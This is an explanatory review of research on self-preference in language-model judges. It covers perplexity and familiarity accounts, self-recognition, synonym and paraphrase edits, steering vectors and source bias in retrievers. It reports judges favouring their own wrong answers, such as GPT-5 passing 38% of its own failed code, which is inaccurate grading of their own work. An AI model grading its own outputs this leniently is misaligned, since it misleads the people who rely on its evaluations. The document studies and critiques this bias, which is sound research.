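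bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other answer)

Each term is a recall rate, the share of human verdicts of one kind that the judge reproduces. A score of zero means the judge agrees with people equally often whether its own answer won or lost. For GPT-4, the counts were:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Agreement with people |
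|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 0.945 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 0.425 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference of 0.520 is its bias score, the highest of the eight judges. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 still picked its own about 58% of the time. This bias barely shows in the totals, because GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9% of these pairs and people chose it in 87.6%.

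However, a fair judge can also get a score well above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model's answer is better in 90% of pairs. The voters and the judge each make mistakes in 10% of pairs, independently and without favouring either model. The voters then choose the strong model in 82% of pairs, and the judge agrees with 89% of those votes. The judge agrees with only 50% of the votes for the other answer, because half of those votes are mistakes. The bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.39. For a weak model whose answer is better in only 10% of pairs, the same error rates produce a score of −0.39.

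Some of the published scores fit this pattern. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B ranked next after GPT-4, with positive scores, while three of the weaker models (oasst-pythia-12B, dolly-v2-12B and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7B) had negative ones. But GPT-3.5, one of the strongest of the eight, scored near zero, so the pattern can't explain all the scores. How much of GPT-4's score of 0.520 is favouritism depends on how noisy the human votes were.

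### Comparing texts of equal perplexity

To test whether perplexity explained the bias, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair, given the user's request. They sorted the pairs into bins by the difference between the two perplexities. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge picked the first answer with how often people did.

Most judges picked the lower-perplexity answer more often as the difference in perplexity grew. The verdicts of four of the six judges in this analysis (Koala, oasst-pythia and both sizes of Vicuna) depended on perplexity more strongly than the human votes did. Stablelm was the clear exception, and the paper is inconsistent about whether dolly was another.

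The researchers then divided the pairs into those that included the judge's own answer and those that didn't. If authorship matters in itself, a judge should pick its own answer more often than another model's answer with the same perplexity advantage. The two rates were similar for every judge except dolly and stablelm. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists because models prefer text familiar to them.

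Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge picks the more predictable answer 65% of the time, whoever wrote it, and that its own answer is the more predictable one in 80% of pairs. It will then pick its own answer in 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35%, or 59%, of pairs, even though authorship has no effect among pairs with the same perplexity difference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports experiments in which models chose between texts. The models shared a preference for model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own.

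### What the bins leave open

The perplexity analysis left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because their perplexities were unavailable. After reading GPT-4's individual verdicts, Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may decide between equally good answers by how well each follows the model's own policies. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A judge could favour answers that follow its policies without responding to predictable wording itself.

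The six judges that remained are small models from 2023 or earlier. The researchers also tested newer Llama models, whose verdicts again depended on perplexity more than people's did. But the data contained no votes on answers by those models, so this test shows that they prefer predictable text but not that this preference causes self-preference. Even among the original six, dependence on perplexity was only loosely related to self-preference. Verdicts by oasst-pythia depended strongly on perplexity, and it assigned lower perplexity to its own answers, yet its bias score was slightly negative.

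This study did not change the perplexity of any text, so something else that varies with perplexity could explain the judges' preference. Low-perplexity answers may be more fluent or more conventional. They may also be longer, because later tokens in a long answer have more context and are easier to predict. Human votes partly control for quality, but a judge that gives more weight to fluency or length than people do would produce the same curves.

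Perplexity also depends on what an answer claims. If a judge mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia, it will assign a higher probability to "Sydney" than to "Canberra" after the words "The capital of Australia is". An answer that repeats the mistake therefore has lower perplexity than a correct one, so a preference for claims the judge agrees with can look like a preference for familiar wording.

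### Judges and answers from the same model family

A later study, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), used stronger controls for quality. It collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The answers came from the same families, but no model judged its own text, so the study measured judges' preference for answers from other models in their own family.

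The researchers first showed that answer quality can easily distort measurements of a judge's preference for its own family. The obvious method compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. Its results had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of each family's answers, and made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased. The researchers instead compared how different judges rated the same answers. Yi's answers got an average support of 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

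Awuni and colleagues also recorded how predictable each judge found the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a statistical model of the verdicts that controlled for quality, length and other factors, the odds that a judge would favour an answer were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's own family. When they added the difference in predictability to the model, this increase shrank to about 12% but was still statistically significant. The family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

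This is some of the best recent evidence for the familiarity account, since it covers four model families and takes answer quality into account. But the researchers rightly call the 61% a description rather than a causal share. Related models learn from similar data, so they may produce similar opinions and layout as well as similar wording, and all of these make a related model's answer easier to predict. The verdicts were also unstable, with judges reversing their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped positions. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which hides any real preference in them.

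### Rubric grading with perplexity held roughly constant

Pombal and colleagues tested the familiarity account on judges' own text. They used rubric grading, where the judge decides whether a single answer meets a stated requirement, such as containing no commas. A program can check every verdict on two of their three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval consists of instructions like the one about commas, and each requirement in LiveCodeBench is a test that code must pass. On the third benchmark, HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, they compared verdicts with the majority vote of five judges from different model families.

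They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with other models' answers as with its own. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed 59.7% of its own failures and 61.5% of other models', a ratio of 0.97, so it judged poorly but didn't favour itself. GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes overall, but it passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38.0%) and only 1.9% of other models', a ratio of about 20.

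Because a strong model's errors might be harder to spot, the researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts on tests that both it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's, though the two programs may have failed the tests in different ways.

For the perplexity analysis, they used the nine judges whose weights are public. They ranked all the outputs by each judge's perplexity, divided them into four equal groups, and recalculated the ratio within each group. If predictable wording were the whole explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 in every group. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and the ones it didn't. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

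| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter of outputs | Own outputs the judge recognised | Own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

On LiveCodeBench, judges remained more lenient with their own code even among the outputs they found most predictable. The remaining preference was tiny on HealthBench and absent on IFEval, as expected if familiarity explains the preference. The three less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios. One ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.17.

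A quarter of all outputs is also a broad category, and a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable ones in it, so familiarity could still account for some of the 1.48. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that controlling for perplexity always removes self-preference.

Recognition separated the ratios much more clearly on LiveCodeBench, and Pombal and colleagues take this as support for the self-recognition hypothesis. The quality heuristic could also explain it, because a judge that rates a program highly may both identify it as its own and wrongly pass it, while a judge that rates its own program poorly may fail it and not identify it as its own. This would explain why judges were harder on their own unrecognised code than on other models' code (a ratio below 1). On IFEval, recognition made little difference.

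Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio also rose with output length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate.

### English answers and unfamiliar languages

Familiarity varies much more between languages than between styles. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, and told them to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges still leaned towards the English answer. The answers came from a multiple-choice test, so the study examines familiarity without having judges rate their own answers.

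A judge may assign high perplexity to an answer just because it would have phrased the answer differently. To try to remove this effect, the researchers collected the judge's natural reply to each question, had GPT-4.1 put each test answer into that phrasing, and calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. This gives a cleaner measure of how surprising the content and the language are to the judge, but it also removes much of the stylistic familiarity that matters most for self-preference.

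In the plotted English and Chinese comparisons for one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

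To measure what language added, Zhou and colleagues fitted two equations to each judge's preferences:

preference = α₀ + α₁ × (difference in log-perplexity)

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log-perplexity) + a separate term for each language

The language terms added most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese, so unfamiliar wording doesn't fully explain the preference for English. Judges evidently marked down Yoruba answers for reasons that perplexity didn't capture, perhaps including a poor understanding of the language.

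The researchers acknowledge that their perplexities are noisy because they couldn't check every rephrased answer by hand. This noise makes perplexity look less important than it is and shifts some of its effect to the language terms. Tokenisers also tend to split Yoruba words into more pieces than English ones, so an average per token may not be quite comparable between the two languages. The results support a limited role for perplexity but don't put a reliable upper bound on it.

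### Changing perplexity in document retrieval

A causal test has to change a text's perplexity without changing its meaning. Researchers have come closest to such a test with dense retrievers, the models behind many search systems. A dense retriever converts a query and a document into lists of numbers and scores the document's relevance by how similar the two lists are. Several popular retrievers rank model-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

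Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite human documents at different sampling temperatures. At a low temperature, a model nearly always chooses the most probable next token, so its text is more predictable. Human annotators found only small differences in quality between the versions. On three collections of documents, rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlations between perplexity and relevance score were all below −0.8, but they were calculated from averages for each temperature, which hide the variation among individual documents.

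Rewriting can still change the meaning slightly, so the researchers made a second estimate. They used only the part of the perplexity difference that came from a document's source, human or model, and calculated how the relevance score changed with it. With two sources, this means dividing the difference in relevance score by the difference in perplexity. If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 and raises the relevance score by 0.5, the estimated effect is −0.05 for each unit of perplexity. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative and 10 were statistically significant.

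The calculation assumes that a document's source affects relevance only through perplexity. But a rewrite by Llama 2 may also be tidier, more formal or more explicit than the original, and the division would count all of those effects as effects of perplexity. This is less of a problem for the temperature experiment because every version compared there came from Llama 2.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Developers first train many retrievers to predict missing words, then to match queries with documents. The researchers prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions, changing a document's internal representation to make its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. A retriever that predicts words better should therefore rank documents more accurately and also have a stronger source bias.

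Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute the role of perplexity. They compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages. They measured the gap in ranking quality between human-written and model-written passages, as a percentage of the average of the two. A positive number means the retriever favours human text. On a collection of scientific passages, the retriever Contriever went from +19.9 before training to −25.5 afterwards. On another collection, it scored +96.4 after training on that collection's human-written passages and −49.7 after training on model-written versions of them.

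The passages in the MS MARCO comparison were the same before and after training. Wang and colleagues had calculated perplexity with BERT, a separate model, so each passage's perplexity would also have been the same. BERT's perplexity therefore can't explain why Contriever's preference reversed. But the retriever's own perplexity might have changed, so Xion and Nejdl measured that as well. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever and counted how often the passage with the lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score.

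The familiarity account predicts that the retriever will prefer the more predictable version well over 50% of the time. On the scientific passages, Contriever did so 42.2% of the time before the MS MARCO training and 46.1% after, so it slightly favoured the less predictable version. The borrowed layer may suit the retrained models badly and give noisy perplexities, which would push the figure towards 50%. But noise alone wouldn't completely hide a strong preference for predictable text.

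These results apply only partly to judges. The retrievers scored documents for relevance and had written none of them. The mathematical argument depends on averaging a document's representation over all its tokens, which a chat model doesn't do when it writes a verdict. So neither a preference for low perplexity in retrievers nor the failure to find one in Contriever shows whether judges have one.

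The methods carry over better. An experimenter could have a judge produce versions of an answer at several temperatures, check that they are equal in quality, and test whether the judge prefers those to which it assigns lower perplexity. The disagreement over retrievers shows why the perplexity should come from the judge itself. Stureborg and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 came from another model, while those of Wataoka and colleagues came from the judges. Because further training reversed Contriever's preference, a result for one version of a judge may not hold for the next. Alternatively, the experimenter could remove the judge's wording altogether, as Chae and colleagues did with their ready-made story elements.

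## Replacing a few words in the judge's own answer

Panickssery and colleagues suggested paraphrasing a judge's text to make it harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng tried a very small version of this, replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms and leaving the competitor's answer unchanged.

### Reading questions with one right answer

The experiment needed questions with an answer key, so that a judge's choice of its own answer could count as right or wrong. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had paid writers to read long stories and magazine articles in full and write four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Other readers then answered the questions with no time limit, and their majority vote set the key. Skimming the text is often not enough to answer correctly. On half of the questions, most people in a separate group who had only 45 seconds with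 each text chose a wrong option.

Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 questions in the dataset's validation set, and proceeded as follows:

1. Five models answered every question: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. An answer consisted of the chosen option and a short reason for it.
2. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two had chosen the right option.
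3. Each model then acted as a judge. It read the passage, the question and two answers, and said which answer was correct. In some pairs one answer was its own, and in others it was a third-party judge.
4. The judge saw every pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers dropped that verdict.

The last step left each judge with a slightly different set of pairs, because the judges were unsure about different questions. The larger models changed their verdicts less often and were also more accurate at both answering and judging.

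The answer key is good but not perfect. When Pang and colleagues had new readers answer a sample of the questions, the majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time. Even a few errors in the key matter, because they can account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of the questions overall. In a made-up example, suppose a model makes 10 real mistakes in 100 questions and correctly answers 2 others for which the key is wrong. Two of its 12 apparent mistakes are then right answers, and if the model prefers them when judging, the experiment counts this as harmful self-preference.

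### How strongly the judges favoured themselves

DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its pairs, but its answer was right in only 66%. It therefore chose its own wrong answer in at least 7% of pairs, and in more if it also rejected some of its right ones. Since it was wrong in 34% of pairs, it chose its own answer in at least 21% of the pairs in which it was wrong. The weaker models often preferred another model's answer when their own was correct.

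In the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong, the accuracy of the three larger judges fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3 was a better judge than Llama 4 Scout overall, but in these cases it did worse than both Llama 4 models. Qwen2.5 7B did about as well in these cases as models nearly five times its size. Question difficulty may explain some of this, since a strong model fails mainly on hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues later re-analysed this set-up with matched wrong answers to find out how much difficulty explains.

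Mahbub and Feng also asked each judge, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. If each had split evenly between the two answers, this correlation would mean that the judge preferred the answer it had identified as its own in about four pairs out of five. The researchers took the correlation as support for the self-recognition hypothesis.

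However, the correlation combines results from several judges, and differences between judges can produce it without any link within a single judge. Suppose one judge says it wrote its own answer in 90% of pairs and prefers that answer in 90%, while a second judge does each in 10% of pairs. Even if the two verdicts are independent within each judge, pooling equal numbers of pairs from both gives a correlation of 0.64. Shared belief could also produce a link within one judge, because the opinion in an answer may lead the judge both to prefer it and to recognise it as its own.

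### Why two synonyms might matter

The idea for the edit came from research on detecting machine-written text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, start from the observation that a model's own text usually sits near a local peak of probability. Small changes to it nearly always make it less probable to that model. Small changes to human text may make it more probable or less. Their detector makes about 100 slightly altered copies of a passage, using another model to refill 15% of the words, and calculates

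d = log p(original) − average of log p(altered copies)

where p is the probability that the suspected model gives to the whole text. If the original has a log-probability of −60 and the copies average −68, d is 8, and the suspected model probably wrote the passage. For human text, d tends to be close to zero. On fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the detector ranked a random machine-written article above a random human one 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this kind.

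Mahbub and Feng reasoned that if a model's probabilities are so sensitive to small changes in its own text, its self-recognition might be too. The analogy is loose, because the detector compares a text with many altered copies, while a judge sees only one version. Small edits also have little effect on the detector's accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues found that it still ranked machine text above human text more than 80% of the time after they had replaced nearly a quarter of the machine text. Replacing two words with synonyms in a 30-word reason changes about 7% of it, so a judge that recognised its own text the way the detector does should hardly have been affected.

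Mahbub and Feng asked Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, to choose two words in the judge's reason and supply synonyms. An outside model was less likely to favour any one judge's vocabulary. The words were not supposed to be function words such as "the" or words from the question, although the published prompt is ambiguous about the second condition and could mean the reverse. The chosen option stayed the same. When the researchers inspected the results, they couldn't tell which words were new, or even which of two versions was the original.

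### More accurate verdicts on the judge's own mistakes

After the edit, all five main judges were better at rejecting their own wrong answers. They also recognised their own answers less often, and the drop was larger for the stronger models. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges, each comparing its own answers with those of the original five models. The table gives their results. Accuracy in the second and third columns is the share of harmful cases in which the judge chose the competitor's right answer. The last column covers all pairs with exactly one right answer, whoever wrote it.

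| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong, before | After | Self-recognition, before | After | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% | −0.26 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% | +0.05 |

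Replacing a few words consistently reduces the preference, but most of it remains. Mistral Small chose its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases before the edit and in 66% afterwards.

Dropping unstable verdicts could have inflated these gains. Suppose a judge has 100 harmful cases and chooses its own answer in 70 of them. The edit then makes 10 of those 70 verdicts depend on the order of the answers. If the researchers applied their rule again after the edit, they would drop those 10 pairs, and the judge's accuracy would rise from 30 out of 100 to 30 out of 90, or 33%, with no new correct verdicts. Three of the four gains in the table are about this size. Mistral Small's gain is too large to explain easily this way, since about 20 of every 100 pairs would have had to drop out.

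### Did the edit make the answers worse?

Mahbub and Feng checked in three ways whether the edit had lowered the quality of the answers.

The researchers had the judges evaluate the same edited answers as third parties. They added up how much the edit changed the verdicts when judges compared their own answers with a competitor's, and when judges had written neither answer. The verdicts changed much more when judges had written one of the answers. The same models filled both roles and judged the same answer pairs, so a difference in ability between two groups of judges can't explain this. The researchers used the same comparison to assess other edits, including replacing four words, adding spelling mistakes and running a program designed to disguise authorship. They argue that a good edit should have a large effect on the verdict of the judge that wrote the answer and a small effect on other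 judges' verdicts.

The third-party check makes it unlikely that lost quality explains the whole effect, but the judge that wrote the answer may be more sensitive to the edits for some reason other than recognizing its own writing. Small edits mostly change close decisions. In a harmful case, that judge has already answered the question incorrectly, while a third-party judge may have answered it correctly and be quite sure of its verdict. The judge that wrote the answer could therefore seem more sensitive just because it is less certain.

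Familiarity is another possible explanation, since rewording a text makes it less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues found that their detector worked less well when a different model calculated the probabilities, which fits this explanation.

For the second check, the researchers used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in place of human raters, and its ratings showed little difference in quality. For the third, they hired 30 annotators to compare 500 answers with their edited versions. Five annotators judged each pair without knowing which version was the original. A statistical test showed no significant preference for either version, and Mahbub and Feng concluded that people judged the two versions equivalent.

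That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a test may fail to find a difference because no difference that matters exists, or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one that does. The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

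To show equivalence, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences of that size in both directions. The 90% confidence interval must lie inside the chosen limits. Suppose the annotators preferred the original in 51.5% of 2,500 independent comparisons, which isn't significantly different from 50%. The 90% interval runs from 49.9% to 53.1%, so the result would show equivalence if the limits were 45% and 55%, but not if they were 48% and 52%.

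The comparisons were also not fully independent, because five people judged each pair. If the five always agreed, there would be only 500 separate results, and the original could win 54% of the time without the difference being significant. Preferences between two versions of one answer are not on the same scale as choices between that answer and a competitor's, so we can't subtract a few points from the judges' gains. But the gains for the additional judges are only 3 to 7 points, and a small loss of quality could contribute to them.

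The human check makes it unlikely that replacing words seriously damaged the answers. Comparing two versions side by side is a good way to notice a clumsy synonym, and 2,500 comparisons would probably have revealed a large effect. Together with the third-party results, the check supports the view that the judges reacted to wording for some reason other than quality as people see it.

### Does weaker recognition explain the change?

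Mahbub and Feng attribute the gains mainly to reduced self-recognition. If they are right, the gains should be largest for the judges whose self-recognition fell most. We can test this with the four additional judges, because their self-recognition fell by different amounts.

The models whose recognition fell the most did not gain the most accuracy. Mistral Small gained 6.74 points of accuracy, about twice as much as any other model, while its recognition fell by only 1.17 points. Kimi K2's recognition fell by 1.10 points and GLM-4.5-Air's by 3.33, yet their accuracy gains were almost identical. Even if each answer a judge stopped recognizing had turned one wrong verdict into a right one, the net fall in recognition would account for less than a fifth of Mistral Small's gain and a third of Kimi K2's. For GPT-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air, it could account for nearly all of the gain.

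Mistral Small's results are a problem for the hypothesis even before the edit. The model identified its own answer only 8.28% of the time and, like GPT-3.5 in Davidson and colleagues' test, usually attributed it to the other model. Yet it chose its own answer in 73% of the harmful cases. If it identified its own answer about as rarely in those cases as it did overall, then in at least about 65% of them it chose its own answer without identifying it as its own.

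The recognition figures cover all pairs, but the accuracy figures cover only the harmful ones, so recognition might have fallen further in the harmful cases than it did overall. Four judges are also too few to show that the two changes are unrelated.

The hypothesis could still hold if a judge reacts to its own text without being able to name the author, which G. and Lindsey's results on how models process their own text make plausible. But the recognition question would then fail to measure the kind of recognition that affects verdicts, so a lower score on it would no longer be evidence that the edit worked by hiding the author. The results would fit implicit recognition and familiarity equally well.

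### Restyled computer code

Mahbub and Feng tried a similar edit on computer programs. From the data of Chen, Wei and colleagues, they took programs that Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had written to solve short Python problems. They kept cases in which the judge's program was wrong and one by any of six competing models was right. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, rewrote the code in a different style, for example by turning a step-by-step loop into a single expression. It had to leave the comments unchanged.

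The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose outputs on the problem's tests had changed, so each remaining rewrite gave the same test outputs as the original program, including any wrong ones. The table shows each judge's accuracy and self-recognition before and after the style change, rounded to whole percentages.

| Competitor | Llama 3.1 70B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 70B: recognition | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B: recognition |
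|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 → 18 | 68 → 68 | 14 → 36 | 36 → 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 → 35 | 43 → 32 | 23 → 55 | 14 → 14 |
| GPT-4o | 37 → 37 | 26 → 17 | 39 → 50 | 7 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33 → 43 | 47 → 43 | 67 → 83 | 0 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 → 22 | 33 → 56 | 38 → 50 | 13 → 13 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14 → 22 | 39 → 26 | 13 → 13 | 33 → 20 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and never fell, so the restyling seems to have helped. But recognition fell in only five of those eight. The other three include the largest accuracy gain in the table, by Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo. In two more comparisons, recognition fell but accuracy stayed the same. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its code against Mistral 7B's, it recognised its own code much more often after the restyling, yet its accuracy did not change.

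These groups are probably very small. Mahbub and Feng report percentages but not the number of pairs. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.2 1B fit a group of six pairs, in which one changed verdict would raise accuracy from 67% to 83%. The largest gain fits an increase from 5 to 12 correct verdicts out of 22. These are too few cases to confirm or rule out a link between recognition and preference.

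The restyled programs gave the same outputs as the originals, so restyling didn't repair the code or break it further on the tests. But it may have changed how easy the code is to judge. A bug may be easier to see in a shorter or more explicit version, for example. The judge would then reject its own program more often because it saw the bug, even if authorship had never affected its verdict. Having third-party judges read the same restyled programs would test this, as it did for the reading questions.

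### The effect on right answers

Synonym replacement that makes a judge less likely to choose its own wrong answers may also make it less likely to choose its own right ones. Mahbub and Feng therefore applied the same replacement to pairs in which the judge's answer was correct and the competitor's was not. Accuracy across both kinds of pair rose for six of the nine judges. The largest rise was 5.35 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 4 Scout each gained 0.49. Llama 4 Maverick lost 1.06 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.80.

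Synonym replacement made Mistral Small choose its own answer less often, whether that answer was right or wrong, but didn't make it better at telling the two apart. Its accuracy rose 6.74 points when its own answer was wrong but fell 0.26 points overall, so it must have rejected more of its own right answers. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, its accuracy when its own answer was right fell by about 7.3 points. The researchers conclude that synonym replacement preserves legitimate self-preference, but for Mistral Small, at least, that can't be entirely true.

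This trade is worse for a strong model. DeepSeek-V3's answer was right in 66% of its pairs in the main experiment, about twice as often as it was wrong, so a loss of about 3 points on its right answers would cancel out a gain of 6 points on its wrong ones. A model that is usually right can therefore become a less accurate judge when it loses some of its preference for its own answers, even if that preference was partly unjustified. This is a drawback for the method because DeepSeek-V3 also had the clearest tendency to overrate its own answers.

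Stronger edits do not necessarily remove more of the preference. When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the competitor's whole answer, harmful self-preference rose.

### Steering the judge's internal activations

Researchers can also change the judge while it is running, instead of editing the answers. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations to push the model towards a certain behaviour. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. A panel of three other models supplied the gold judgments.

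They built the vectors in two ways. In the first, they averaged the judge's activations over unbiased choices and subtracted the average over biased ones. In the second, they adjusted a vector step by step until it made the desired verdicts more probable. They tried each method with and without labels showing who wrote each summary. For comparison, they used the prompt to warn the judge about its bias, and fine-tuned it on the panel's verdicts. The table shows how many of the judge's original choices each method reversed. A good method should have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

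| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

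Mahbub and Feng cite this work to show that their own method is safer, but they misprint the figures for legitimate self-preference as 0.47% and 0.93%. Barzdukas and colleagues report the fractions 0.47 and 0.93, which means the steering vectors reversed between 47% and 93% of the judge's correct choices of its own summary. Mahbub and Feng also say that steering reversed about half of the correct decisions, but this is true only of the best of the four vectors.

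The averaged vectors reversed nearly all of the judge's choices of its own summary, whether those choices were right or wrong, but few of its choices of the competitor's summary. They seem to have pushed the judge towards the competitor's text in general, as synonym replacement did with Mistral Small, but far more strongly. Fine-tuning removed only half of the biased choices but did much less harm to the correct ones.

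The comparison between steering and synonym replacement is rough. Barzdukas and colleagues counted reversed verdicts by one small judge on summaries, while Mahbub and Feng measured the net change in accuracy for nine judges on questions with an answer key. The standard of quality for the summaries was a panel's verdicts, which are less reliable than an answer key. When people checked those verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% overall but with only 43.8% in the cases that counted as biased, so many of the choices that steering reversed may not have been mistakes.

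## Putting the competitor's answer in the judge's style

Synonym replacement makes the judge's answer look slightly less like its own. Mahbub and Feng also tried judge paraphrasing, in which the judge rewords the competitor's answer without changing its meaning, while the judge's own answer stays the same. They used the same questions, main judges and scoring as in the synonym experiment. If judges favour their own answers because of their style, they should have less reason to prefer them when both answers are in that style.

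In a talk about this research, *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, Feng (2025) shows two answers to a question about how a ship navigated through an alien cosmos in "The Starbusters", a science-fiction story. One answer picks option A, that the crew calculated the route, and cites "Bayne's astrogation" and the crew's efforts to plot a course. The other picks option B, that they sighted alien stars. Its only reason is that the text mentions this, "which corresponds to option B".

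Suppose the correct option is A, and the competitor chose A while the judge chose B. The judge might then reword the competitor's reason as "The text mentions that the crew calculated their route, which corresponds to option A."

When judges put the competitor's right answer into their own words, they chose it less often, so harmful self-preference rose. Mahbub and Feng had expected this rewriting to reduce harmful self-preference more than synonym replacement had. Self-recognition also rose, as judges became better at identifying which of the two answers had originally been theirs.

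### The case for shared belief

Mahbub and Feng explain the rise by shared belief. Their argument has four steps:

1. Both answers are now in the judge's style, so the judge can't use style to tell them apart.
2. The rewording kept the competitor's meaning, so its answer is as good as before.
3. The judge still picks its own answer, and does so more often.
4. The answers still express different opinions, so the judge must be picking the one it agrees with.

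The conclusion depends on the claim about quality, which the paper leaves implicit. The researchers infer that a judge can favour an answer because it resembles the judge's style or because it expresses an opinion the judge shares, and that the shared opinion still has an effect once the style is removed. They therefore suggest aiming only to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior view, rather than to eliminate self-preference.

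The judge could still use agreement with its own choice of option, because rewording the reason doesn't change which option an answer chose. A judge that still rates B as correct can pick the answer marked B without using either reason.

### Why the preference rose

Shared belief can explain why some self-preference remained, but not why it rose. Before the rewording, the judge's own answer had two advantages, a familiar style and an opinion the judge agreed with. Putting the competitor's answer in the same style removed the first advantage, so self-preference should have fallen.

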